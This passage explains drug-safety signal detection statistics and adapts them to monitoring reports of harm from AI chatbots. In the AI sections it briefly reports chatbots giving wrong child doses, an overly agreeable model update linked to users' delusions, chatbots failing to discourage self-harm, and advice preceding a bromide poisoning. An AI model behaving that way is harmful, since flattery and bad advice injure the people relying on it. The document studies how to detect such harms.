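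IC = log₂ [(20 + 0.5) / (2.4 + 0.5)] = log₂ (20.5/2.9) = 2.8

An IC of 0 means that the database has as many reports as expected, and each extra point doubles the ratio of actual to expected reports. An IC of 2.8 therefore means about seven times as many reports as expected.

All of these are estimates from a limited number of reports, so analysts also calculate how far chance could have moved them. For the PRR, the usual 95% confidence interval comes from

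ln PRR ± 1.96 × √[1/*a* − 1/(*a* + *b*) + 1/*c* − 1/(*c* + *d*)]

which here gives a range from 6.2 to 15.5. Chance alone is a poor explanation for an excess this large, though a bias in reporting could still produce it.

### Shrinking estimates that rest on few reports

Tiny expected counts can easily produce large ratios. Grieve contrasts a single report where analysts expected 0.01 with 100 reports where they expected 1. Both give a ratio of 100, but the single report could easily be a coincidence or a typing error. A big database contains many drug-event pairs with very small expected counts, so pairs like the first would top a list sorted by the raw ratio.

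Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that a drug and an event are probably unrelated, and giving that assumption less weight as reports accumulate. The IC does this by adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts, so that every pair starts with a ratio of 1. This adjustment, called shrinkage, lowers the ratio for the single report from 100 to 1.5/0.51, or about 3, but lowers the ratio for the hundred reports only to 100.5/1.5, or 67.

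The IC's lower 95% limit differs even more between the two cases. For the single report it is about −2.2, far below zero, which gives no reason to investigate. But shrinkage doesn't have to delay the discovery of a rare reaction for long. If analysts expect 0.1 reports of an event, the lower limit is still below zero after two reports but rises to about 0.5 after a third.

The FDA uses a more elaborate version, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker. It replaces the fixed half with an estimate, drawn from the whole database, of how the ratios of observed to expected counts usually vary. It models this variation as a mixture of two gamma distributions, then combines that mixture with the count for each pair to produce the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), a shrunken ratio of observed to expected reports. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio exceeds the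 EBGM's lower limit, EB05.

### Where regulators set the thresholds

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) proposed minimum criteria that analysts still use: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table depart from what chance would produce. When a drug and a reaction are unrelated, it exceeds 4 slightly less than 5% of the time. In the jaundice example, it is about 126.

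Other regulators use different formulas and cut-offs. The British ones below apply to serious reactions to established medicines. They come from *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality*, a set of slides by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA.

| Measure | Value in the jaundice example | Common threshold | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 9.8, lower limit 6.2 | PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4, three reports | MHRA in the past |
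| ROR | 10.8, lower limit 6.5 | Lower limit above 1, with three or five reports | EudraVigilance, Netherlands |
| IC | 2.8, lower limit 2.1 | Lower limit above 0 | Uppsala Monitoring Centre |
| EBGM | Depends on the rest of the database | EB05 at least 2. In the UK, EBGM at least 2.5, EB05 at least 1.8 and three reports | FDA, MHRA |

The choice of formula matters less than the choice of threshold, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). A low threshold overwhelms the experts with false alarms, and a high one delays or prevents real discoveries. Even if the test uses the lower limit of a 95% interval, about 2.5% of unrelated pairs would pass by chance, so screening 100,000 such pairs would produce about 2,500 false alarms.

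To reduce false positives, EMA advises raising the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum proportional reporting ratio (PRR). A drug that raises the risk of jaundice by half may never reach a PRR of 2. If 1.5% of its 10,000 reports mention jaundice, compared with 1% of reports for other drugs in a large database, the PRR is only 1.5, but chance is an unlikely explanation for so many reports. A rule based only on the lower limit of the PRR's confidence interval would flag this drug, but the criteria of Evans and colleagues would miss it because they require a PRR of at least 2.

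To be stricter, some researchers require a pair to pass several tests at once. *Oritavancin safety*, a study of reports about an antibiotic, counted a pair only if it met the thresholds for the ROR, PRR, IC and EBGM. This reduces the number of flags, but all four measures are calculated from the same reports, so their agreement is not independent evidence, and any bias in the reports affects all of them.

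### When one product hides another

Because each drug's ratio depends on the reports about every other product, a flood of reports about one product can hide a problem with another. Suppose 400 new reports arrive that link jaundice to an unrelated herbal remedy. The migraine medicine still has 20 jaundice reports out of 200. But jaundice now appears in 500 of the 10,200 reports about other products, so its background share has risen from 1% to nearly 5%:

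PRR = (20/200) / (500/10,200) ≈ 2.0

The medicine is as dangerous as before, but its PRR has fallen from 9.8 to about 2, an effect drug safety specialists call masking. The expected count has risen from 2.4 to 10, and the IC has dropped to 1.0. Whether anyone notices the medicine now depends on which rule the regulator uses. It still just meets the criteria of Evans and colleagues, but it fails the British test because 20 reports against 10 expected is a ratio of only 2, even before shrinkage. If 800 extra reports had arrived instead of 400, the PRR would be about 1.2, and the medicine would fail every test in the table above.

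Analysts can check for masking by listing the products with the most reports of an event and recalculating the ratio without the dominant one. The MHRA faced this problem on a large scale in 2021, when it received about 425,000 reports on COVID-19 vaccines and 64,000 on other products. It assesses vaccines separately from medicines because people report different things about them and vaccinated people are generally healthier. For the COVID-19 vaccines, it calculated expected counts both from vaccine reports alone and from vaccine and medicine reports together.

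A drug's own reports can also hide a reaction that affects only one group of patients. If only children get it and most reports concern adults, the overall ratio may look normal. EMA therefore recommends considering separate calculations by age group or country. In large international databases, such subgroup analysis has found more real reactions with fewer false alarms. A small database may not have enough cases in each group for this to work.

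### What publicity does to the ratio

Publicity about a suspected harm can raise a drug's ratio without any change in the drug. Suppose a newspaper reports that the migraine medicine may damage the liver, and doctors then send in 30 more jaundice reports about old cases they had not reported. The medicine now has 50 jaundice reports out of 230, and its PRR rises from 9.8 to 21.3, although no additional patient has fallen ill. The effect of stimulated reporting on the statistics is called notoriety bias. The lawyers' reports about isotretinoin and bowel disease would have had the same effect, since they concerned one drug and one illness.

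The bias can also work in the opposite direction, with a scare about one side effect making another harder to find. If the newspaper had written about headaches instead, and 800 patients had reported them, the 20 jaundice reports would be 20 out of 1,000. The PRR for jaundice would fall to about 2.0, as low as in the masking example.

Analysts can look for both effects by recalculating the ratio month by month and comparing it with the dates of the news coverage.

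### Why a ratio is not a risk

A PRR of 9.8 means that jaundice makes up 9.8 times as large a share of this drug's reports as it does of other drugs' reports. It doesn't mean that patients on the drug are 9.8 times as likely to get jaundice, because the share also depends on what else people report about the drug.

Suppose 100,000 people take the migraine medicine and 100,000 take a rival that often causes nausea. People file 4,000 reports about the rival, mostly about nausea, and 40 of them mention jaundice. That is 1% of its reports, the same as the background rate, so its PRR is about 1 and no screen would flag it. But the rival has twice as many jaundice reports as the migraine medicine, from the same number of patients. If the same share of jaundice cases is reported for both drugs, patients on the rival get jaundice twice as often.

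Drug safety specialists disagree somewhat about how much the size of the ratio means. EMA notes in its guideline that ratios correlate with the relative risks found in later studies, and therefore argues against setting the threshold for the ratio too high. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by members of the Italian chapter of the International Society of Pharmacovigilance, describes the correlation as moderate to weak and limited to certain kinds of reaction. The two positions are compatible, because a weak correlation is a reason not to ignore small ratios but is far from enough to rank drugs by danger.

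The disease that a drug treats can also raise the ratio. Reports about a diabetes drug will often mention high blood sugar because the patients already had it. Analysts sometimes try to correct for this by comparing a drug only with others for the same disease, but that can hide real reactions. The Italian review gives the example of cancer drugs. Many of them damage the heart, so a new one that does too may not stand out from the others, even if the risk looks alarming compared with medicines in general. The reviewers would start with the whole database and use the narrower comparison as a check.

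A low ratio doesn't prove that a drug is safe either, because of masking. Even a ratio well below 1 doesn't mean that a drug protects people, since doctors may not think to report the event with that drug. Published research often ignores these limits. The Italian review cites an examination of 100 randomly chosen studies. Many of them overstated the case for causation, compared the safety of drugs, or gave doctors advice that the data could not support. Such studies are easy to produce because anyone can download the reports from open databases and run the formulas.

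### How well the methods find real reactions

A well-known example concerns rifabutin, an antibiotic given mainly to people with HIV, and uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye. In the data that Grieve presents, 41 of the 55 reports about rifabutin mention uveitis, compared with 754 of 592,712 reports about all other drugs. The PRR is 586 and chi-squared is 22,740, so the pattern is clearly unusual. The ROR from the same table is about 2,300, while the ratio behind the IC, which adds 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts, is only about 72. All three measures flag the pair, but they differ too much for their exact values to be informative.

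Doctors did not discover this reaction through the statistics, however. According to *Drug-induced uveitis*, most of what they know about it comes from case series published in the early to mid-1990s, one of which described just seven patients. Those articles may also have prompted other doctors to report uveitis with rifabutin in particular, which would have raised the ratio. The example shows that the formula picks up a strong known reaction, but not that it would have done so before doctors did.

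Evans and colleagues tried their criteria on 15 newly marketed drugs with especially many reports in the British database. Between 1996 and 1998, 481 drug-event pairs met the criteria. Known reactions accounted for 70% of them, and 13% were probably effects of the patients' illnesses. The remaining 17%, about 80 pairs, needed further investigation. It is encouraging that most of the flagged pairs were real reactions. But experts had to sort through all 481 to find the 80 that might be new reactions, and the test didn't measure how many reactions the method missed.

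In *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in EudraVigilance post-authorization data* (2010), EMA researchers checked when a simple rule would have flagged each of 405 medically important reactions that regulators had added to the official information on 191 products between 2003 and 2007. The rule required three reports and a PRR with a lower limit above 1.

| Result | Reactions | Share |
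|---|---|---|
| Flagged before regulators raised the issue by other means | 217 | 53.6% |
| Flagged later | 79 | 19.6% |
| Not flagged during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

When the rule flagged a reaction earlier, it did so by an average of 2.45 years. It produced 1,561 flags that needed an expert's assessment, or 7.2 for every reaction caught early. That workload seems reasonable for two years' warning of a serious harm, though regulators would not have gained the full two years in practice, because a flag based on three reports might not have persuaded anyone to act. The rule failed to give early warning of almost half the reactions, so the researchers recommended using it to supplement the established methods rather than replace them.

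Other researchers test the formulas on reference sets, lists of drug-event pairs that experts have already judged to be real or false. They measure sensitivity, the share of real reactions that a method flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flags that are real. In *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, a study of delayed reactions, the ROR's sensitivity was between 60% and 87%. For reactions that began at least a week after treatment, it flagged 60% of those with five or more reports and 74% of those with 15 or more. At least 93% of its flags were real.

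The mix of real and false pairs in the test list can explain the gap between that 93% and EMA's seven assessments per early catch. Suppose a method flags 60% of real reactions and 5% of false ones. If half the drug-reaction pairs in a test are real, 92% of its flags will be right, but that falls to about 20% if only one pair in 50 is real, which is closer to the share in a full database. The reference set in *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances* has 165 real pairs and 234 false ones, covering 181 drugs and four harms such as liver injury and heart attack. A method that flagged every pair in that set would be right 41% of the time. Sensitivity, the share of real reactions a method flags, changes less between a test and real work, although it too depends on which reactions the testers chose.

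Reference sets also tend to make the formulas look better than they are, because they contain well-known reactions. Doctors report these readily, so the ratio is already high by the time of the test. A fairer test would use only the reports that arrived before the reaction became known. *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* dates its reactions to support such tests, and applies the FDA's method to them.

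### What clinicians still find by reading

A pair flagged by a formula is only a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It counts as a full signal only after someone with medical knowledge has read the reports. This reviewer checks whether the official product information already covers the reaction, whether the patients' stories are similar, and whether several reports describe the same patient. Outsiders who download the FDA's data can't do this properly unless they separately request the written case descriptions, which the public files leave out to protect patients' privacy.

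Regulators also read many reports that no formula has flagged. The MHRA's statistical filter removes about 85% of drug-event pairs, but certain reports bypass it, including those about deaths, children and a list of especially worrying conditions. Each week, staff review the previous week's fatal and serious reports. For new medicines under additional monitoring, they look at all new British reports and use the EBGM only for reference. This makes sense because new medicines have too few reports for stable ratios, and regulators have the most to learn about them.

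Reading reports works best for events that are rare and often caused by medicines, such as a severe skin reaction or a dangerous disturbance of heart rhythm. Grieve notes that three to five reports can be enough for a signal when the event is rare. Reading reports works much less well for heart attacks, which are so common that a doctor has little reason to suspect a medicine. Regulators do better to look for those in health records.

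A doctor can sometimes notice an unusual pattern without a database. In 1959 a physician named Sutherland described three newborn babies who had turned grey and died after injections of the antibiotic chloramphenicol, and published the cases in the hope that colleagues would report similar ones. That same year, Burns and colleagues compared babies given chloramphenicol with babies given other antibiotics or none, and confirmed the link.

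## Finding unusual patterns in reports about AI models

The drug safety formulas compare reports of one event with one product against everything else in a database. For AI reports, the event can be any code from a shared dictionary, such as "wrong medicine dose, child". The product is harder to define because a general-purpose model changes often, does many unrelated jobs and is built into other companies' apps. An analyst has to decide what to count as the product and what to compare it with, and every choice hides some faults.

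### Choosing the comparison

Suppose 27 of the 1,800 reports (1.5%) about Model K, a hypothetical model used in the travel app Rovella and other products, concern wrong doses for children. The share for other models is 1%, so the proportional reporting ratio is 1.5, below the minimum of 2 that Evans and colleagues proposed. But 10 of the 27 come from the 100 reports about Rovella, a share of 10%. Model K's other products have 17 such reports out of 1,700, or 1%, the same as other models. The fault probably lies in Rovella's instructions, and only a comparison between products would reveal it. Analysts should also compare models, because if the fault lay in the model and 50 small apps had two reports each, comparing products would find nothing.

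Comparing a model with its previous version seems natural because mostly the same people use both, and it can give early warning of problems. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examines posts on a large Reddit forum about the chatbot. Posts about emotional engagement, such as relying on ChatGPT for mental health support or becoming attached to it, began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Public discussion of the problem began much later. However, the researchers found the rise in hindsight, and its timing does not prove that GPT-4o caused it.

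A new release also changes what people write about. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) compared about 7,600 Reddit posts from before OpenAI released GPT-5 with about 9,100 from after, and found that the share complaining of declining performance rose by 9.3 percentage points. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found a similar jump in posts reacting to model changes. Someone whose companion sounds different has a real grievance, but a surge of such complaints is weak evidence that the new version is more dangerous. The surge would also shrink the share of reports about wrong doses, and could hide a new medical fault.

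Comparing versions also misses faults that both versions share, and a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute a slowly developing harm to whichever version was running when someone reported it. Dai and colleagues describe Reddit threads about people who developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT. The threads appeared around the time of the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of April 2025, but many of the cases had been going on for weeks, so that update could not fully explain them.

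A provider can remove some of these distortions by giving the new version to a random tenth of its users without telling anyone who has which version. Both groups then read the same news and use the same report form, so a difference in their reports probably comes from a difference between the versions.

Comparing rival models can reveal a fault that one company has carried from version to version. This requires an outside body that collects reports on several companies. The comparison is easily distorted, because a company with a prominent report button will receive more complaints than one that hides it, and rivals may attract different users. If every chatbot gives wrong doses for children, none will stand out, just as a new cancer drug that damages the heart may look normal beside other cancer drugs that do the same.

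Analysts can also compare different uses of the same model, such as medical questions and programming. This shows which uses draw the most complaints, but people notice some failures much sooner than others. A programmer whose code crashes knows within minutes, while a patient harmed by bad advice may never realize that the advice was the cause. A low number of medical complaints is therefore weak evidence that the medical advice is good.

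### What conversation counts add

Unlike most drug regulators, an AI provider that runs its own model can count conversations by version, product and day, so it can calculate reporting rates directly, though these rates can still be misleading.

Suppose the old version of a chatbot draws 4 reports of harm per million conversations and the new one draws 6. The new version looks 50% worse. But the provider has also added a report button, and the share of harms that users report has doubled from 2% to 4%. Dividing each rate by the share reported gives the true rate:

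old version: 4 / 0.02 = 200 harms per million

new version: 6 / 0.04 = 150 harms per million

Harm has actually fallen by a quarter.

In practice, no provider will know the share reported that precisely. In the earlier example, a log sample of 50 harmful conversations gave a share of 4%, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 14%. Dividing 6 per million by those limits gives a true rate between about 43 and 1,200 per million, so the provider could not tell whether the new version was better or worse. Even with 40 complaints among 1,000 harmful conversations, the range would be about 110 to 210 per million. At 150 harms per million, finding 1,000 harmful conversations would require searching nearly 7 million, which is only feasible with software.

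A change in how people use the model can also mislead. Suppose medical conversations draw 50 reports per million and all others draw 1. If medical conversations grow from 5% to 10% of the total, the overall rate rises from about 3.5 to 5.9 per million, even though the model has not become worse. Calculating a separate rate for each type of use avoids this mistake.

The rate of harm also depends on the unit used. An agent's eight-hour task and a question about the weather may each count as one conversation. Counting harms per conversation will make the agent look dangerous, while counting them per step may make it look very safe. A provider that publishes a rate should state which unit it used.

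### A test that runs while reports arrive

Checking the reports every day also makes false alarms more likely. A statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when run once will do so far more often if an analyst repeats it daily and stops at the first positive result. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that allows for constant checking. It uses only reports about a system to look for groups of people whom that system harms more often than average. The groups may overlap and need not be demographic. The paper gives batches of a medicine as an example, so for AI the groups could be defined by model version or type of use.

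The test compares a group's share of the reports, μ, with its share of everyone who used the system, μ₀. An analyst chooses a factor β in advance, and for each group the null hypothesis is

μ < β × μ₀

If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the test raises an alarm once there is strong evidence that the group sends more than 20% of the reports.

Dai and colleagues get the best overall results from a method that works like betting. A gambler starts with one euro and, before each report, bets that it will come from the group. With a moderate stake, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If 20% of reports come from the group, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. If 40% do, the money typically grows by about 7% per report.

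The alarm sounds when the money reaches a target equal to the number of groups divided by the acceptable chance of a false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% chance, the target is 290 euros. If the null hypothesis is true for a group, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 290 euros is at most 1 in 290, however long the game lasts. Across all 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10%. In the 40% example, the gambler would need about 80 reports. (The real method adjusts the stake as it goes.)

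The number of reports needed rises slowly as groups are added. With 10,000 groups the target would be 100,000 euros, but because the gambler's money compounds, reaching it would take only about twice as many reports. This suits AI, where an analyst may want to check every combination of version, product and use, although alarms will still take longer for small groups.

An alarm shows only that a group is over-represented among the reports. To draw a conclusion about harm, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that the person suffers harm. It counts mistaken reports as well as true ones. For one group, the ratio is ρ_G. The group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is then

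relative risk = (μ / μ₀) × (ρ / ρ_G)

The first factor is how much more often than average the group reports, and the second corrects for how readily it reports harm. If the group's ratio is at most *b* times the average, the second factor is at least 1/*b*, so over-representation of at least β implies a relative risk of at least β/*b*. For example, if a group sends at least 1.75 times its share of the reports and its ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means it suffers harm at least 40% more often than average.

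The weak point is *b*, because nobody can work it out from the reports alone.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

COVID-19 vaccines can cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. Dai and colleagues ran their test on the myocarditis reports in VAERS in order of arrival, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β at 2, the betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Studies confirming the pattern in young men came out later.

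This is a good result, but the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. In early 2021, somebody would first have had to notice it, perhaps from published case descriptions. Young men also get myocarditis more often than most people without any vaccine, so a test that compares their share of reports with their share of vaccinations would pick up some of that difference even if the vaccine were harmless.

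For the mortgage test, the researchers used 2019 data on applicants to three large American lenders, split into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income. No complaints data existed, so they simulated three patterns of complaining. The table gives averages over 100 runs of the betting method, with the true relative risk of the first group the method flagged.

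| Who complains | Highest reporting ratio of any group, relative to average | First alarm with β = 1.2 | First alarm with β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 reports, relative risk 1.70 | 16,425 reports, relative risk 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 2.3 | 519 reports, relative risk 1.65 | 9,977 reports, relative risk 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with weak finances | 2.7 | 403 reports, relative risk 1.65 | 4,629 reports, relative risk 1.76 |

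The first groups flagged were refused loans more often on average, even when most complaints came from people the lenders had good reason to refuse. But the mathematics did not guarantee this. If everyone who is refused a loan complains, one group's reporting ratio is 2.3 times the average, so even with β at 1.8 the guaranteed relative risk is only 1.8/2.3, or about 0.8. The test succeeded because the real disparities were large. A faster, less strict version did worse in one setting. With β at 1.6 and mostly weak applicants complaining, it flagged a group after 271 reports on average, but the flagged groups had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

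### Where the test would fail for chatbots

The test requires each group's share of users. A provider knows this for versions and products, but often not for age, health or state of mind, which may matter more. The person harmed may also not be a user, like the boy whose mother asked Rovella about malaria tablets.

Reporting habits also vary far more than a *b* of 1.25 allows for. In the Californian study of AI scribes, a test that grouped doctors by specialty could easily have flagged sleep medicine just because one specialist reported diligently. Counting each reporter once would help, but it would not remove differences in reporting habits between groups.

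The test can also miss serious harm. People whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may be the worst affected and the least likely to complain. If so, their cases would make up a tiny share of the reports, and the test would not flag the problem.

The basic version of the test also assumes that reports arrive independently. One popular screenshot can prompt hundreds of people to report the same fault in a day. Dai and colleagues say that analysts can relax this assumption, but doing so would still require a realistic model of how publicity spreads, and nobody has a reliable one for chatbots.

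Finally, the test compares each group with the average. If an update harms all types of user equally, no type will stand out.

The test suits the random release described earlier much better. The provider knows what share of conversations the new version handles, and users who don't know which version they have should report harm at about the same rate for both, which keeps *b* close to 1. If the new version handles 10% of conversations and the test shows that it accounts for more than 17.5% of the reports, its rate of harm is probably at least 1.75 times the average.

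### Reading public incident data

Outsiders don't know how many conversations people have with a model, and they must rely mostly on databases built from news stories. Two 2026 proposals describe ways to look for trends in these databases despite those limits. Both come from a taskforce at Arcadia Impact and share three authors, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts each type of harm into one of six phases, as health agencies do with epidemics. A harm may have no recorded cases, occur rarely, or grow faster than use of the technology. It may then settle at a steady level, with or without effective controls, or become rare because controls work. Each phase suggests a different response, from monitoring alone to audits.

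The researchers checked the idea using data on self-driving cars, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision. They compared those reports with the 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. When they assigned phases to each series separately, the phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

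In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian. In California's records, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the news-based data, self-driving incidents rose slightly after the suspension because press coverage surged. Some mismatch is expected because the news data also include incidents outside California and Teslas with a human driver supervising. Even so, news data that don't reflect the shutdown of a major fleet are a poor guide to trends.

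The second case, deepfakes, has no official record to check the findings against. Abraham and colleagues adjusted counts of 296 incidents from 2017 to 2025 for Google searches and for the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The date is uncertain because a finer division of the same data puts the main jump in January 2023. GitHub popularity also measures programmers' interest rather than how many deepfakes people make.

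The labels are even less reliable. Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes since March 2022 count as a steady harm with effective controls. The paper instead describes them as a steady harm without effective controls, on the grounds that no known measure has achieved a lasting reduction. This judgement is reasonable, but it reverses the rules' result. For self-driving cars, moving one threshold reclassifies 26 of 128 months, and two of the six phases never occur.

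Abraham and colleagues accept that formulas alone cannot determine the phase, and they recommend that expert panels decide it using the data. To demonstrate this, they read the self-driving reports and identified Cruise's expansion and withdrawal as turning points. This is a weak test of expert judgement because the same team had already analysed the state's records.

The other proposal is a narrower method for checking whether harm is growing faster than use. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) first define the people or systems at risk, what exposes them, the harm and the period. They then estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods. If use and harm per use both rise, the problem is "escalating". If use rises but harm per use falls, it is "mitigating". If use falls, the problem is "concentrating" when harm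 per use rises and "receding" when it falls. When the evidence is too poor to tell, they label the question "unclassifiable".

| Harm studied, United States | Harm, 2024 and 2025 | Exposure, 2024 and 2025 | Harm per exposure | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm | 2.4 and 4 million conversations | 4 and 12 million conversations about self-harm | 60% and 33% | Mitigating |
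| Self-driving cars causing injury or damage | 537 and 1,021 crashes | 57 and 187 million miles | 9.4 and 5.4 per million miles | Mitigating |

In the chatbot case, raw counts would have given very different estimates of how much harm grew, depending on the source. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. The number of people those entries described, as totaled by the researchers' software, rose about five-thousandfold, from 2 to at least 10,014, mainly because two of the 2025 entries were general accounts covering large numbers of people. In the OECD's monitor, the number of people rose fourfold, from one to four, after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

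Their own estimate relies heavily on data from OpenAI. The company had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that figure to every chatbot. They also used OpenAI's results on how often its models respond badly, which they interpreted as 60% until July 2025 and 8% by the end of the year. Those results came from deliberately difficult conversations, so the millions in the table are probably too high. The evidence of improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's account of its own models. Some other chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, may not have improved at all.

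Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They give "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%, but these weights depend on their own rough guesses about the size of the errors. They also warn that a reassuring label can hide growing harm, and estimate that 1.6 million more conversations went badly in 2025 than in 2024.

The self-driving result is firmer because the crash data come from mandatory federal reports, though the researchers had to extrapolate the 2025 mileage. Abraham and colleagues also found a falling rate per mile in California, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify wrongful arrests based on facial recognition or most of the deliberate misuse they examined, usually because nobody publishes how often the exposure occurs.

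Chatbot providers could supply much of the missing data. If each company published how many conversations about self-harm it handled each year, and how many in a random sample went badly, outsiders would no longer have to apply OpenAI's figures to other companies.

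## Judging whether the product caused the harm

An unusual pattern in the reports is a reason to investigate, but it cannot show that the product caused the harm. To decide that, drug safety specialists study individual cases and then check whether the evidence from many patients fits together. Both tasks are harder with chatbots because a chatbot's answer usually does harm only by influencing what a person believes or does, whereas a tablet acts on the body whatever the patient thinks of it.

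### Timing, stopping and restarting

When the Danish patient develops jaundice three weeks after starting a migraine medicine, an assessor first looks at the timing. If the jaundice began before the first tablet, the medicine cannot have caused it. The next step is dechallenge, stopping the medicine to see whether the reaction fades. Improvement suggests that the medicine was the cause, though many illnesses fade without help. If the jaundice returns when the patient takes the medicine again, which specialists call a positive rechallenge, coincidence becomes much less likely.

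Doctors seldom restart a suspected medicine on purpose, because the reaction could be worse the second time. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a positive rechallenge, in which the reaction returns after the medicine is restarted, in only 6,228 of the nearly 1.5 million FAERS cases from 2024, or 0.4%. The assessor therefore relies heavily on ruling out other explanations, such as a virus, gallstones, alcohol or another medicine.

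The WHO-UMC system, from WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, has six categories for judging whether a medicine caused an event. A case is "certain" if the timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and the reaction faded when the patient stopped the medicine and, where necessary, returned when they restarted it. It is "probable" if the patient improved after stopping and other causes are unlikely, even if nobody restarted the medicine. It is "possible" if the timing fits but a disease or another drug could also explain the event, and "unlikely" if the timing is wrong or another cause is more convincing. A case is "conditional" while assessors seek more information, and "unassessable" if they cannot get enough to judge it.

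### Scoring a case

Naranjo's scale replaces this overall judgement with ten questions. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) assigns points to each answer. A reaction that scores 9 or more is classed as "definite", 5 to 8 as "probable", 1 to 4 as "possible", and 0 or less as "doubtful".

A case involving both a chemical and a chatbot shows how the scale works. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. The table shows the scores for bromide as the suspected cause of his psychosis.

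| Question | Points for yes / no | Answer in this case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established this reaction? | +1 / 0 | Yes, doctors knew it well in the early 20th century | +1 |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 / −1 | Yes | +2 |
| Did the patient improve on stopping, or with an antidote? | +1 / 0 | Yes, over three weeks in hospital | +1 |
| Did the reaction return on restarting? | +2 / −1 | Nobody tried | 0 |
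| Could another cause alone explain it? | −1 / +2 | Arguably, since he lacked vitamin B12 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | Nobody tried | 0 |
| Did the blood contain a toxic level? | +1 / 0 | Yes, 1,700 mg per litre, where 7.3 is the normal maximum | +1 |
| Did the reaction vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | Unknown | 0 |
| Had a similar drug caused it in this patient before? | +1 / 0 | No known instance | 0 |
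| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 / 0 | Yes, abnormal blood chemistry | +1 |
| **Total** | | **Probable** | **5** |

The answer about other causes is open to dispute. A severe lack of vitamin B12 can cause psychosis, but an assessor might decide that so much bromide leaves no serious rival. The score would then be 8, which is still "probable". The man also received an antipsychotic drug, which could explain some of his improvement, but he stayed well after coming off it. (Strictly, Naranjo and colleagues excluded accidental poisoning from their definition of a drug reaction, so they did not design the scale for a case like this.)

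### How far assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues had six assessors judge 63 published cases. When the assessors used only written definitions of the categories, any two of them agreed on 41% to 57% of cases. With the ten questions, agreement rose to 83% to 92%. The assessors disagreed most on the question about other causes.

Later users of the Naranjo scale have not always agreed as closely. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors used it to score 40 cases, and some pairs agreed on as few as 43% of them. Overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement.

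More detailed instructions do not guarantee more agreement either. *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) compares the loosely worded WHO-UMC categories with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart meant to improve on Naranjo's scale. Two assessors judged each of 48 hospital cases with both methods. They chose the same category in 34 cases with WHO-UMC and in only 22 with the flowchart. Personal habits also seemed to affect the verdicts, since one assessor leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely", whichever method they used. *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) compares ten methods on 44 cases and also notes that the verdict can depend on the method.

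Practice on shared cases helps assessors agree. The three experts in Ha and colleagues' study missed their target for agreement in a first trial, discussed their differences, and then reached 0.76 in the main study. The best language model tested as an assessor matched the experts fairly well overall (0.64) but did badly on "possible" cases. That is a serious weakness for automating the assessment of chatbot harms, because many of those harms are "possible" cases.

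Agreement among assessors also does not prove that they are accurate because, as Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge, they could all be wrong, and there is no list of correct answers to check them against.

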